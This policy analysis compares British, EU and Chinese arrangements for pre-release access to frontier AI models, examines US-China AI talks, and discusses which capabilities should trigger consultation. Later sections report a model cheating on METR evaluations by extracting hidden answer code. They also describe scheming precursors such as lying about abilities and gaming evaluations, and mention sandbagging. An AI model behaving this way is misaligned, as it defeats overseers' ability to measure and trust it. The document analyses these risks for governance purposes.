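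Accounts differ on how strong the restriction was. Politico described a freeze on sharing until the American review was complete. Bloomberg wrote that the companies had to withhold models until American authorities "deemed them secure", which sounds more like a veto. Either way, the companies had no legal duty to give AISI a model, and they had good reason to avoid annoying the White House, which had taken Anthropic's best product offline in June. Anthropic appeared to comply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

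The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the next day that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He said AISI was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change, and in his speech he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit.

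Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The actual interruption could have been longer, since AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1. It could also have been narrower than the headlines implied. The Indian Express reported that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and Narayan did not list every model AISI was now testing.

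He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain regained access through diplomacy, but the American government could ask companies to withhold models again. Britain therefore depends on the goodwill of the developer and its home government, either of which can end that access without breaking British law.

### What Britain might add

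In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a "power to stop" as separate gaps, and listed pre-release safety evidence separately from both. Parliament could fill only the first gap by requiring companies to supply models for testing while leaving them free to launch those models. AISI's access would then no longer depend on a company's willingness to cooperate, but an American developer might face contradictory instructions from the British and American governments.

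Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest that it study neglected problems, such as how to trace what AI agents do, and help British firms become trusted evaluators. These are sensible ways to keep the institute useful, but neither would give ministers notice of a new capability before its release.

Even reliable pre-release access may come late. In a letter to the prime minister, published on 30 November, AISI warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before launch, and that some models may never reach the market (summarised by Inc. Russia). AISI plans draft standards on monitoring, risk management and openness about automated research, but these will be voluntary too. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered companies AISI's help with independent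 evaluation and has asked, but not required, them to be transparent.

### What developers must tell Brussels

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets deadlines, whereas Britain relies on informal agreements. The Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities that could cause serious harm across the Union. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

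Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a long training run, so the Commission told them in its July 2025 guidelines to estimate the total before the run starts. The notice can therefore arrive months before a release, compared with the 30 days in the American order.

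However, an early notice contains little about danger. The developer must show that the model meets the threshold, which concerns its size. At that stage nobody knows whether the finished model will be good at hacking or designing pathogens. A smaller model with a dangerous skill might not trigger the notice, although the Commission can designate such a model itself, including after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

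More useful information comes through the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements to evaluate its models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it has to show compliance another way.

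Under the safety chapter, a signatory prepares a report on each model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The report covers the model's evaluations, the risks they revealed, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for going ahead. It is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market, so officials may first read it on launch day. If the developer launches in the United States first, officials may read the report after Americans have started using the model.

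The Code lets a signatory send an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office accepts that the signatory is acting in good faith. For a launch on 1 July 2026, the full report could arrive as late as 22 July. The interim report must include the reasons for proceeding, but officials would have to wait for much of the supporting detail.

Signatories also promise to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. This promise could stop a dangerous release, but each company makes the judgment itself, using criteria it writes.

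### What Brussels can ask for, and what it can stop

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request documents by a set deadline. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. AISI has to negotiate with developers for the same documents and access.

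The Act's "structured dialogue" is the closest thing it has to a consultation channel. The AI Office may open a dialogue before it requests information, asks for access to a model, or requires a developer to change or withdraw a model. A developer has no right to a dialogue, whereas New START's commission had to meet if either side asked.

None of these powers to obtain information forbids a launch. The Commission could use an early notice to start asking questions while a model is still in training, but the Act does not require the developer to hold the model back until it has answered. To that extent the EU's arrangement resembles New START as the United States interprets it, though the two differ in what can happen next.

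Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The article calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Except in urgent cases, the Commission must give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

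If the developer offers during a dialogue to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This is probably the most promising part of the EU's system for consultation without a freeze, because the model can stay online while they talk and the developer cannot quietly drop its promise afterwards. It works much less well for open-weight models, because the Commission can only stop the developer from distributing the model further.

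### Filing before launch in China

China's main rules on public chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The quoted phrase is vague enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

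Read literally, the older rules that Article 17 relies on do not give regulators a veto. Rules from 2018 require a provider to submit a security assessment before a new service goes online, but the provider can do the assessment itself. The algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, let a provider file within ten working days after the service starts. A company that followed only the text of these rules could assess its own chatbot, submit the report, launch and then file.

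In practice, regulators run a separate filing process for generative AI before launch. In April 2024, the CAC told providers to go through its local offices, which publish application forms for a "launch filing" (*shangxian bei'an*). A company submits its security self-assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords and test questions. The local office examines the application before passing it to the national regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

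Chinese law distinguishes a filing (*bei'an*) from a licence (*xuke*), so formally the company is putting its service on record rather than asking permission. But regulators can still reject an inadequate application or ask for changes, and because the Interim Measures set no deadline for them to finish, they can delay a launch indefinitely without formally refusing it. They can also order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

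### Whether the Chinese review reaches frontier capabilities

TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, and breaches of commercial secrecy and privacy. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer.

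These numbers make the test stricter than anything in the British or European arrangements, but they are the wrong measure for warning of new capabilities. A model that can break into a well-defended network could pass if it reliably declines to discuss forbidden political subjects. TC260-003 advises providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

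China's rules that took effect in 2026 do not clearly close the gap. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. It doesn't define a dangerous capability or require developers to submit models that have one. Rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July. The December 2025 draft focused on emotional dependence and protecting children. It required security assessments when a provider launched such a service or reached one million registered users, regardless of the underlying model's capabilities.

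Chinese officials know about the wider risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and its misuse to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and doesn't oblige regulators to raise these risks with companies. A regulator worried about a chatbot could presumably still raise them during the launch filing, since the company needs the filing to go through.

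Another gap is that the Interim Measures exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can use a model internally without a launch filing. The Measures also regulate services and do not specifically address the publication of weights. A Chinese developer might therefore need to complete a filing before opening a chatbot but not before posting the same model's weights on a foreign website.

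### The three arrangements compared

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | AISI or the developer, by agreement | The developer, by notifying the Commission; the AI Office can then ask questions | The provider, by applying to its local internet regulator |
| What the developer must disclose | Nothing by law; in practice, often a working model | The facts that put the model over the threshold, then documents and access on request; Code signatories add a safety report | A self-assessment, test questions, blocked keywords and other documents |
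| Deadline | None in law | Two weeks for the notice; launch day for the safety report, with up to 15 business days' grace | Before public launch |
| Duty to discuss concerns | None | Duty to answer formal requests; dialogue only if the AI Office opens one | No separate duty, but the filing depends on satisfying officials |
| Power to stop a release | None for AISI | No approval before launch; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards | Close to a veto over public services in China |
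| Main weakness | The developer or its home government can end access | The detailed report may arrive too late to affect the launch | The tests concentrate on content, and publishing weights may fall outside the rules |

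## Can one state raise another state's models?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but nothing they have published gives either one a right to raise a particular unreleased model with the other. American officials also expect the two sides to compare how they test models before release. That would be closer to consultation, though evaluators could compare methods without naming any model.

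### What Washington and Beijing agreed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two countries planned the talks for mid-September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. These would be the first official talks between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, according to Chen (*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026).

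Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the White House's account of the results. China published its own the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

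The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" and sets the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text uses the term AI and sets it "in" November. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt that wording.

More importantly, neither passage defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that at talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The White House did not include that definition in its account. Six weeks later, Bessent still gave no start date for the channel and no procedure for handling alerts, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes,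 2026).

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later does not confirm this expectation. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but the article does not mention testing.

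It does not mention military AI either. Yet AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent may well be right, since governments choose what to include in their summit summaries. But New START showed the risk of an important understanding appearing in only one side's account.

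Trump went further the same day and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what these would require, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). This was a change of tone from before the September summit, when he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). The leaders' next chance to add detail is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

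### Warnings, test methods and named models

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into the control systems of power stations and plans to publish the weights in six weeks.

The incident channel would help if the model escaped from the laboratory's network during a test and got into the network of an American utility. Beijing could tell Washington that this was an accident before American officials concluded that it was an attack. If the tests went smoothly, Beijing would have no incident to report, and Washington might not hear of the model until it was published.

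An exchange of test methods could help address the danger earlier, but indirectly. American evaluators might describe a good way to measure a model's hacking skill, and the Chinese laboratory might try it and discover how capable its own model was. But the Chinese side would not have to disclose the result, or even that the model existed.

A right to raise the model would let Washington ask about it as soon as it had reason to think the laboratory was building it. Beijing would have to reply, and might explain who was responsible for the model, whether anyone had tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and what the laboratory planned to do about the results. The laboratory could still publish the model on schedule.

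No public agreement between states appears to give one state the right to raise another's AI models for consultation, although governments may have private understandings. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a binding treaty, provides for its parties to meet and exchange information. But it generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The European Union can demand documents about a foreign model from the company that made it, but the company's home government has no duty to answer.

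An American diplomat can still bring up a Chinese model, and the Chinese side may choose to answer, but the diplomat has no way to insist. Unlike New START's rules, the published terms of the US-China dialogue include no provision for either side to call a meeting. In the six-week example, the weights could be online before the next meeting.

### Who would know the answer

A government may know very little about a model that another state asks about. If the Chinese government asked about an unreleased American model, US officials might never have seen it, because companies share models voluntarily. Executive Order 14409 also wouldn't cover a question about biological risks, so the question would have to go to CAISSI, if the developer had an agreement with CAISSI, or to the developer itself.

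Even well-informed American officials could struggle to answer Beijing's questions about a company's model. Passing on the company's test results could break the confidentiality terms under which it gave officials early access, and other companies might then stop sharing their models. A workable arrangement would probably need the developer's consent to each answer, or an agreed list of facts that officials may disclose.

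Chinese regulators have more power over their companies but may not have better information, because the launch filing focuses on content. They could presumably demand more information if Washington raised a concern, but they would first need to know which tests to ask for.

The two countries would also want different things from a right to ask. Leading Chinese developers often publish their weights, so American testers can examine a Chinese model on the day it comes out, but by then it is too late to stop the model from spreading. The strongest American models mostly stay on their developers' servers. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists both open-source models and China's access to American models among the issues the dialogue needs to settle. Washington would mainly want warning before publication, and Beijing would want information about models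 that its experts cannot easily examine even after release, so the two might be able to strike a bargain.

Another problem is that responsibility is divided within each government. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists officials from four other Chinese bodies: the state planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the CAC, which runs the launch filing. The same four supported China's side in earlier talks with the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Arms control diplomats know how consultation works, but they don't supervise AI companies. To answer a question about a model, they would need to get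 the facts from the CAC or another body, which might have its own reasons to protect the company.

Responsibility on the American side is also divided among agencies. Geopolitechs reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier talks. The Treasury leads it now, although the NSA and CAISI do the testing.

The two sides can also send delegations with different expertise. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts to the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. An evaluator who wants to discuss how a model behaved in a test will make little progress with a diplomat whose job is to keep relations stable.

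Trade negotiators took over much of the coordination in 2026. One practical reason, according to a Fudan University analysis citing Reuters, is that the trade teams already meet often and have a fairly stable channel. The analysis also predicts that the AI talks will lean towards trade matters such as export controls. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. If the same officials handle chips and safety, either side may suspect that a question about a model is really a move in the chip dispute, which could hurt consultation.

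Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders who endorse talks without capable agencies behind them get "a channel rather than a process". The agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise someone to act on what they hear. Washington should worry about this as much as Beijing should, because CAISI has a small budget and a series of its directors have left quickly.

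### The objection to global regulation

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "globalist regulation", which could make it harder to agree on a right to raise another state's models. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, so Washington has some reason to fear that bilateral talks could lead to that.

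These objections apply more to an international regulator than to a right to ask questions. A clause that let each country raise questions about the other's models, and explicitly allowed developers to release them during consultations, would not create a regulator or a licensing requirement. The United States wanted consultation on those terms under New START.

The administration may still dislike it because of the race with China. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on 20 November, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan says that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, Washington could accept incident alerts fairly easily because they don't threaten its lead, whereas questions about unreleased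 American models might threaten it.

### What an honest answer gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals keep arming even when both would save money by agreeing to stop. An agreement to limit weapons works only if each side can check that the other is complying, but the access this requires can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. If reassurance requires more access than a state can safely allow, the two sides cannot make a deal.

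One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons needed to learn about the security services that might be hiding them. Those services also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same information could help someone who wanted to overthrow or kill him. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors regardless of how many weapons it still had.

The problem looks worse for AI models than for missiles, because a missile inspector leaves without the missile, while a tester who copies a model's weights has the whole model. The developer could keep the weights and let foreign testers send questions through a supervised connection. The testers would still see what the model could do, and might copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

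Talking about a model can reveal secrets even if the other state never gets access to it. Suppose Beijing asked whether an American model could find flaws in a common type of industrial software. Chinese developers would learn from an honest yes that the skill was achievable and worth pursuing, and Chinese hackers would learn where to look for flaws. Asking a question can also reveal secrets. If Washington asked about an unannounced Chinese model, Beijing would start looking for Washington's source. American officials weighed the same risk in the 1970s before they brought up Soviet weapons.

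In September 2026, the US government wanted even British testers to wait for new models, so it is unlikely to give a rival early access.

But Coe and Vaynman's argument is about agreements that limit arms, and a duty to consult sets no limit to verify. Without requesting access to a Chinese model, Washington could ask who was responsible for it and whether anyone had tested it for biological risks. The answers would reveal fairly little, but Washington would not know whether they were true.

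That uncertainty may not last long if the model is about to be released. Once a developer publishes the weights, foreign experts can test the model themselves and compare the results with what they were told. A government that expects to attend the next meeting has some reason not to lie about what its rival can check within weeks. The check is weaker for a hosted model, because its safeguards may hide abilities that its developer saw in testing.

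Answering also gives away less as release approaches, since customers and rivals will soon discover much of what the model can do. A model that a company or an army intends to keep to itself has no release date, so its secrets stay valuable. Rivals would therefore find it easier to agree on a right to raise models that are close to release, but that right would not cover some of the systems that worry them most.

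### Talks before verification

Some Chinese scholars want to start with steps that require no inspection. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Tsinghua University scholar who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel crisis exercises, discussions of terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. She worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A paper published by Tsinghua University warns of the same danger with cyber incidents and argues for keeping channels open during periods of rivalry.

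Talks like these are most promising where the two governments fear the same thing. Bessent has said that future discussions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak. Neither government wants a terrorist group to design a pathogen with an AI model, whichever country built it. If American testers found that a Chinese model gave dangerous help, Beijing would have a reason to listen, even if it could not verify all their findings. Beijing would have much less reason to be candid about a model that gave its own army an advantage.

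Regular meetings also make it easier to ask questions later. An American evaluator who has compared tests with a Chinese counterpart for a year knows whom to contact about a worrying model and is more likely to spot an evasive reply. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly thought the September summit mattered because it set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating, even though it produced no major breakthrough.

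The results so far are limited. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes of the Geneva talks as modest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can verify that promise, and it is hard to tell how much the Geneva talks contributed to it. In Trump's second term, the two governments held no official talks devoted to AI for almost 20 months. Developers released several generations of models in that time, so with gaps that long, the governments could easily miss the chance to discuss the model that mattered.

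The dialogue could move towards consultation without solving the verification problem. The two governments could agree that either may ask about one of the other's models and must get a reply within, say, two weeks, while the developer stays free to release it. "We don't know" would be an acceptable reply. The government that asked would then know that nobody in authority had examined the model, and embarrassment might push the other government to ask its own company.

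## What would count as a new capability worth raising?

A new capability is worth raising when someone has a specific reason to think that a model could help cause serious harm in a way that earlier models could not. This standard suits a channel that only opens a discussion, because tests of AI models are too unreliable for officials to wait for proof, and a mistaken question does fairly little harm. It would be a poor standard for banning a release because it requires so little evidence.

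### Why a missile is easier to define

New START could define an intercontinental ballistic missile partly by its range, though the two sides still argued about "new kinds" of weapon. New capabilities are harder to define for an AI model because better instructions can let the same model do more, whereas they don't increase a missile's range.

A finished AI model can improve in roughly that way. Developers run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tasks, stores its notes and connects it to tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two harness settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with no further training. One change let the model keep its earlier reasoning, which the official harness discarded after every move. The other summarised the older parts of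 a long session instead of deleting them. Outside programmers can use the same settings, so a model may be more capable when customers use it than it was when a government tested it.

Models also do better when they can use more tokens, the fragments of text they read and write, on each attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports giving models up to 100 million tokens for one simulated attack. AISI thought they would probably do even better with more.

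Deciding when to check for new capabilities is also hard, because a company may use a model internally for months before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. A new biological weapons capability would not by itself trigger that duty until Anthropic released the model.

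### Computing power and benchmark scores

The EU's threshold for training compute can give officials notice of a model months before its release, but it doesn't identify a particular capability to discuss. Anthropic has used compute more modestly, to schedule tests. The 2024 version of its policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so using three times the computing power three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. The six-month limit catches gains that a count of training compute would miss. This was a sensible schedule, but officials would have no reason to call a meeting until they had the test results.

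A benchmark score, which is a model's result on a standard set of tasks, at least gives people something specific to discuss. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on such scores in their safety policies, unlike most developers. The NSA's classified cyber threshold also comes from a benchmarking process.

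Choosing a trigger score is difficult. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A trigger at 80 percent would have missed both models, although the near-tripling of the score was the important change. OpenAI responded to the trend by planning as if each new model could reach its High level.

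A fixed benchmark score also can't distinguish between models once they are all close to the maximum. When people first compared GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the two looked similar because both were close to the maximum on many of the available cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) included newer, harder tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

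### The companies' own thresholds

Many developers describe dangerous abilities in words rather than numerical scores. METR counts nine companies whose safety policies set capability thresholds, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such policies have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

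Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The higher one concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. The baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date is useful because each new model might otherwise look like only a small step beyond the last.

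These descriptions match what officials fear more closely than any score does, but nobody can test them directly. No company will ask students to build a weapon, so evaluators have to use substitutes such as questions about laboratory work. Anthropic concedes that it cannot say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It revised its definition for novel weapons in May 2026. Six weeks later it revised the one for automated AI research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize". A government that borrowed these definitions would have to decide whether to follow each revision.

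The companies' policies also differ in what they cover. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for hacking, the skill Mythos is best known for. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate framework written to comply with California law. OpenAI does track hacking, but the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold as vague and possibly late, because AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work.

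OpenAI's handling of its Astra model suggests that a duty to consult would work better if it began when a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, because talks could then start while testing continues. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and said it would work with government agencies on testing.

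The developer still makes that decision, and may have reasons to make it slowly. GovAI notes that Anthropic's original policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Admitting that a model was near that level could therefore be very expensive. A developer has less to lose from admitting this early if doing so only starts a consultation.

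### A government's reasoned concern

All of this depends on the developer having looked for the right capabilities. The Decoder reports that OpenAI puts autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) in "research categories" for risks that are poorly understood or hard to evaluate. A government might have good reason to ask about one of these before OpenAI has defined a threshold for it. START I similarly let either party raise a weapon that it thought "could be" a new kind.

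Developers could reasonably worry that officials would use vague concerns to seek trade secrets. The clause could require officials to name the capability and the harm they fear, and to say why they suspect this particular model. They should not have to prove that the model has the capability, because the purpose of asking is to find out whether it does.

Epoch AI's work on Mythos shows why naming the capability matters. Finding a flaw in software is a different skill from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. This increase may not reflect a leap in the ability to find flaws, because Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search,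 and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had reportedly already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The evidence on writing exploits was much clearer, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large improvement. An official would have got a useful answer by asking whether Mythos could turn known flaws into working attacks more often than earlier models. Asking whether it was "dangerous at hacking" would have started an argument about all the evidence at once.

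| Trigger | When it can first apply | What it gives officials to discuss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | The need for tests | Does not identify a capability |
| Benchmark score | After a test | Performance on particular tasks | Depends on the test and harness |
| Developer's threshold | When the developer thinks the model may reach it | A described danger | The developer writes and applies it |
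| Government's concern | Whenever officials have a reason | A specific question about a model | Officials may know too little to ask |

### One model, several measurements

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model has to work out. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in a standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent in a harness that used memory features OpenAI had designed for its models.

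More reasoning does not explain the gap. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the harness with OpenAI's features, well above its best result in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely shared reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the rise was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

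These games do not measure anything dangerous, but a cyber test involves the same choice. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score is usually the better guide for a warning about misuse, since a determined attacker will look for the setup that works best.

The results were even more spread out when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

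Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper figure is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. For officials worried about hacking, the cheating might matter more than the time horizon, because a model that breaks into its own test has shown some of the relevant skill.

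METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. This approach seems reasonable, but it relies on judgement and partly on evidence from the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but a government would want its own evaluators to be free to raise a concern without the developer's approval.

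Two versions of a model can differ in ability even when they share a name. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, versions saved at different points in its development. In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the earlier checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts and the later one finished 6. The later checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had reported in April that the earlier version could not complete it.

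With only ten attempts, luck may explain part of the difference, and neither network had active defences. But if officials had ended their discussion after the first test, they would have relied on results from a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI attributes some of the public disagreement about Mythos to people comparing different versions. A consultation record should identify the checkpoint, harness and token budget used for each result, and either side should be able to reopen the discussion if any of these changes substantially.

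### Reporting early signs

Officials would have more time if developers reported the skills that lead up to a dangerous capability. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call these "precursory capabilities", simpler skills a model needs before it can do the harmful thing. They compare the model to a burglar, who needs good hand-eye coordination before learning to pick locks, and must know how to pick locks before emptying a vault.

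Pistillo and Stix arrange such skills in zones that lead towards a "red line", a level of risk unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model must be able to reason about itself before it can reason about the people overseeing it. Further along, it can pursue goals covertly and lie about its abilities. In the last zone, it can game evaluations undetected.

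Pistillo and Stix propose that a developer tell a government AI safety institute about a precursor as soon as internal tests reveal it. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model approached the red line. They consider the two weeks the EU's AI Act allows for notice too long, and they object that companies often publish test results only at release.

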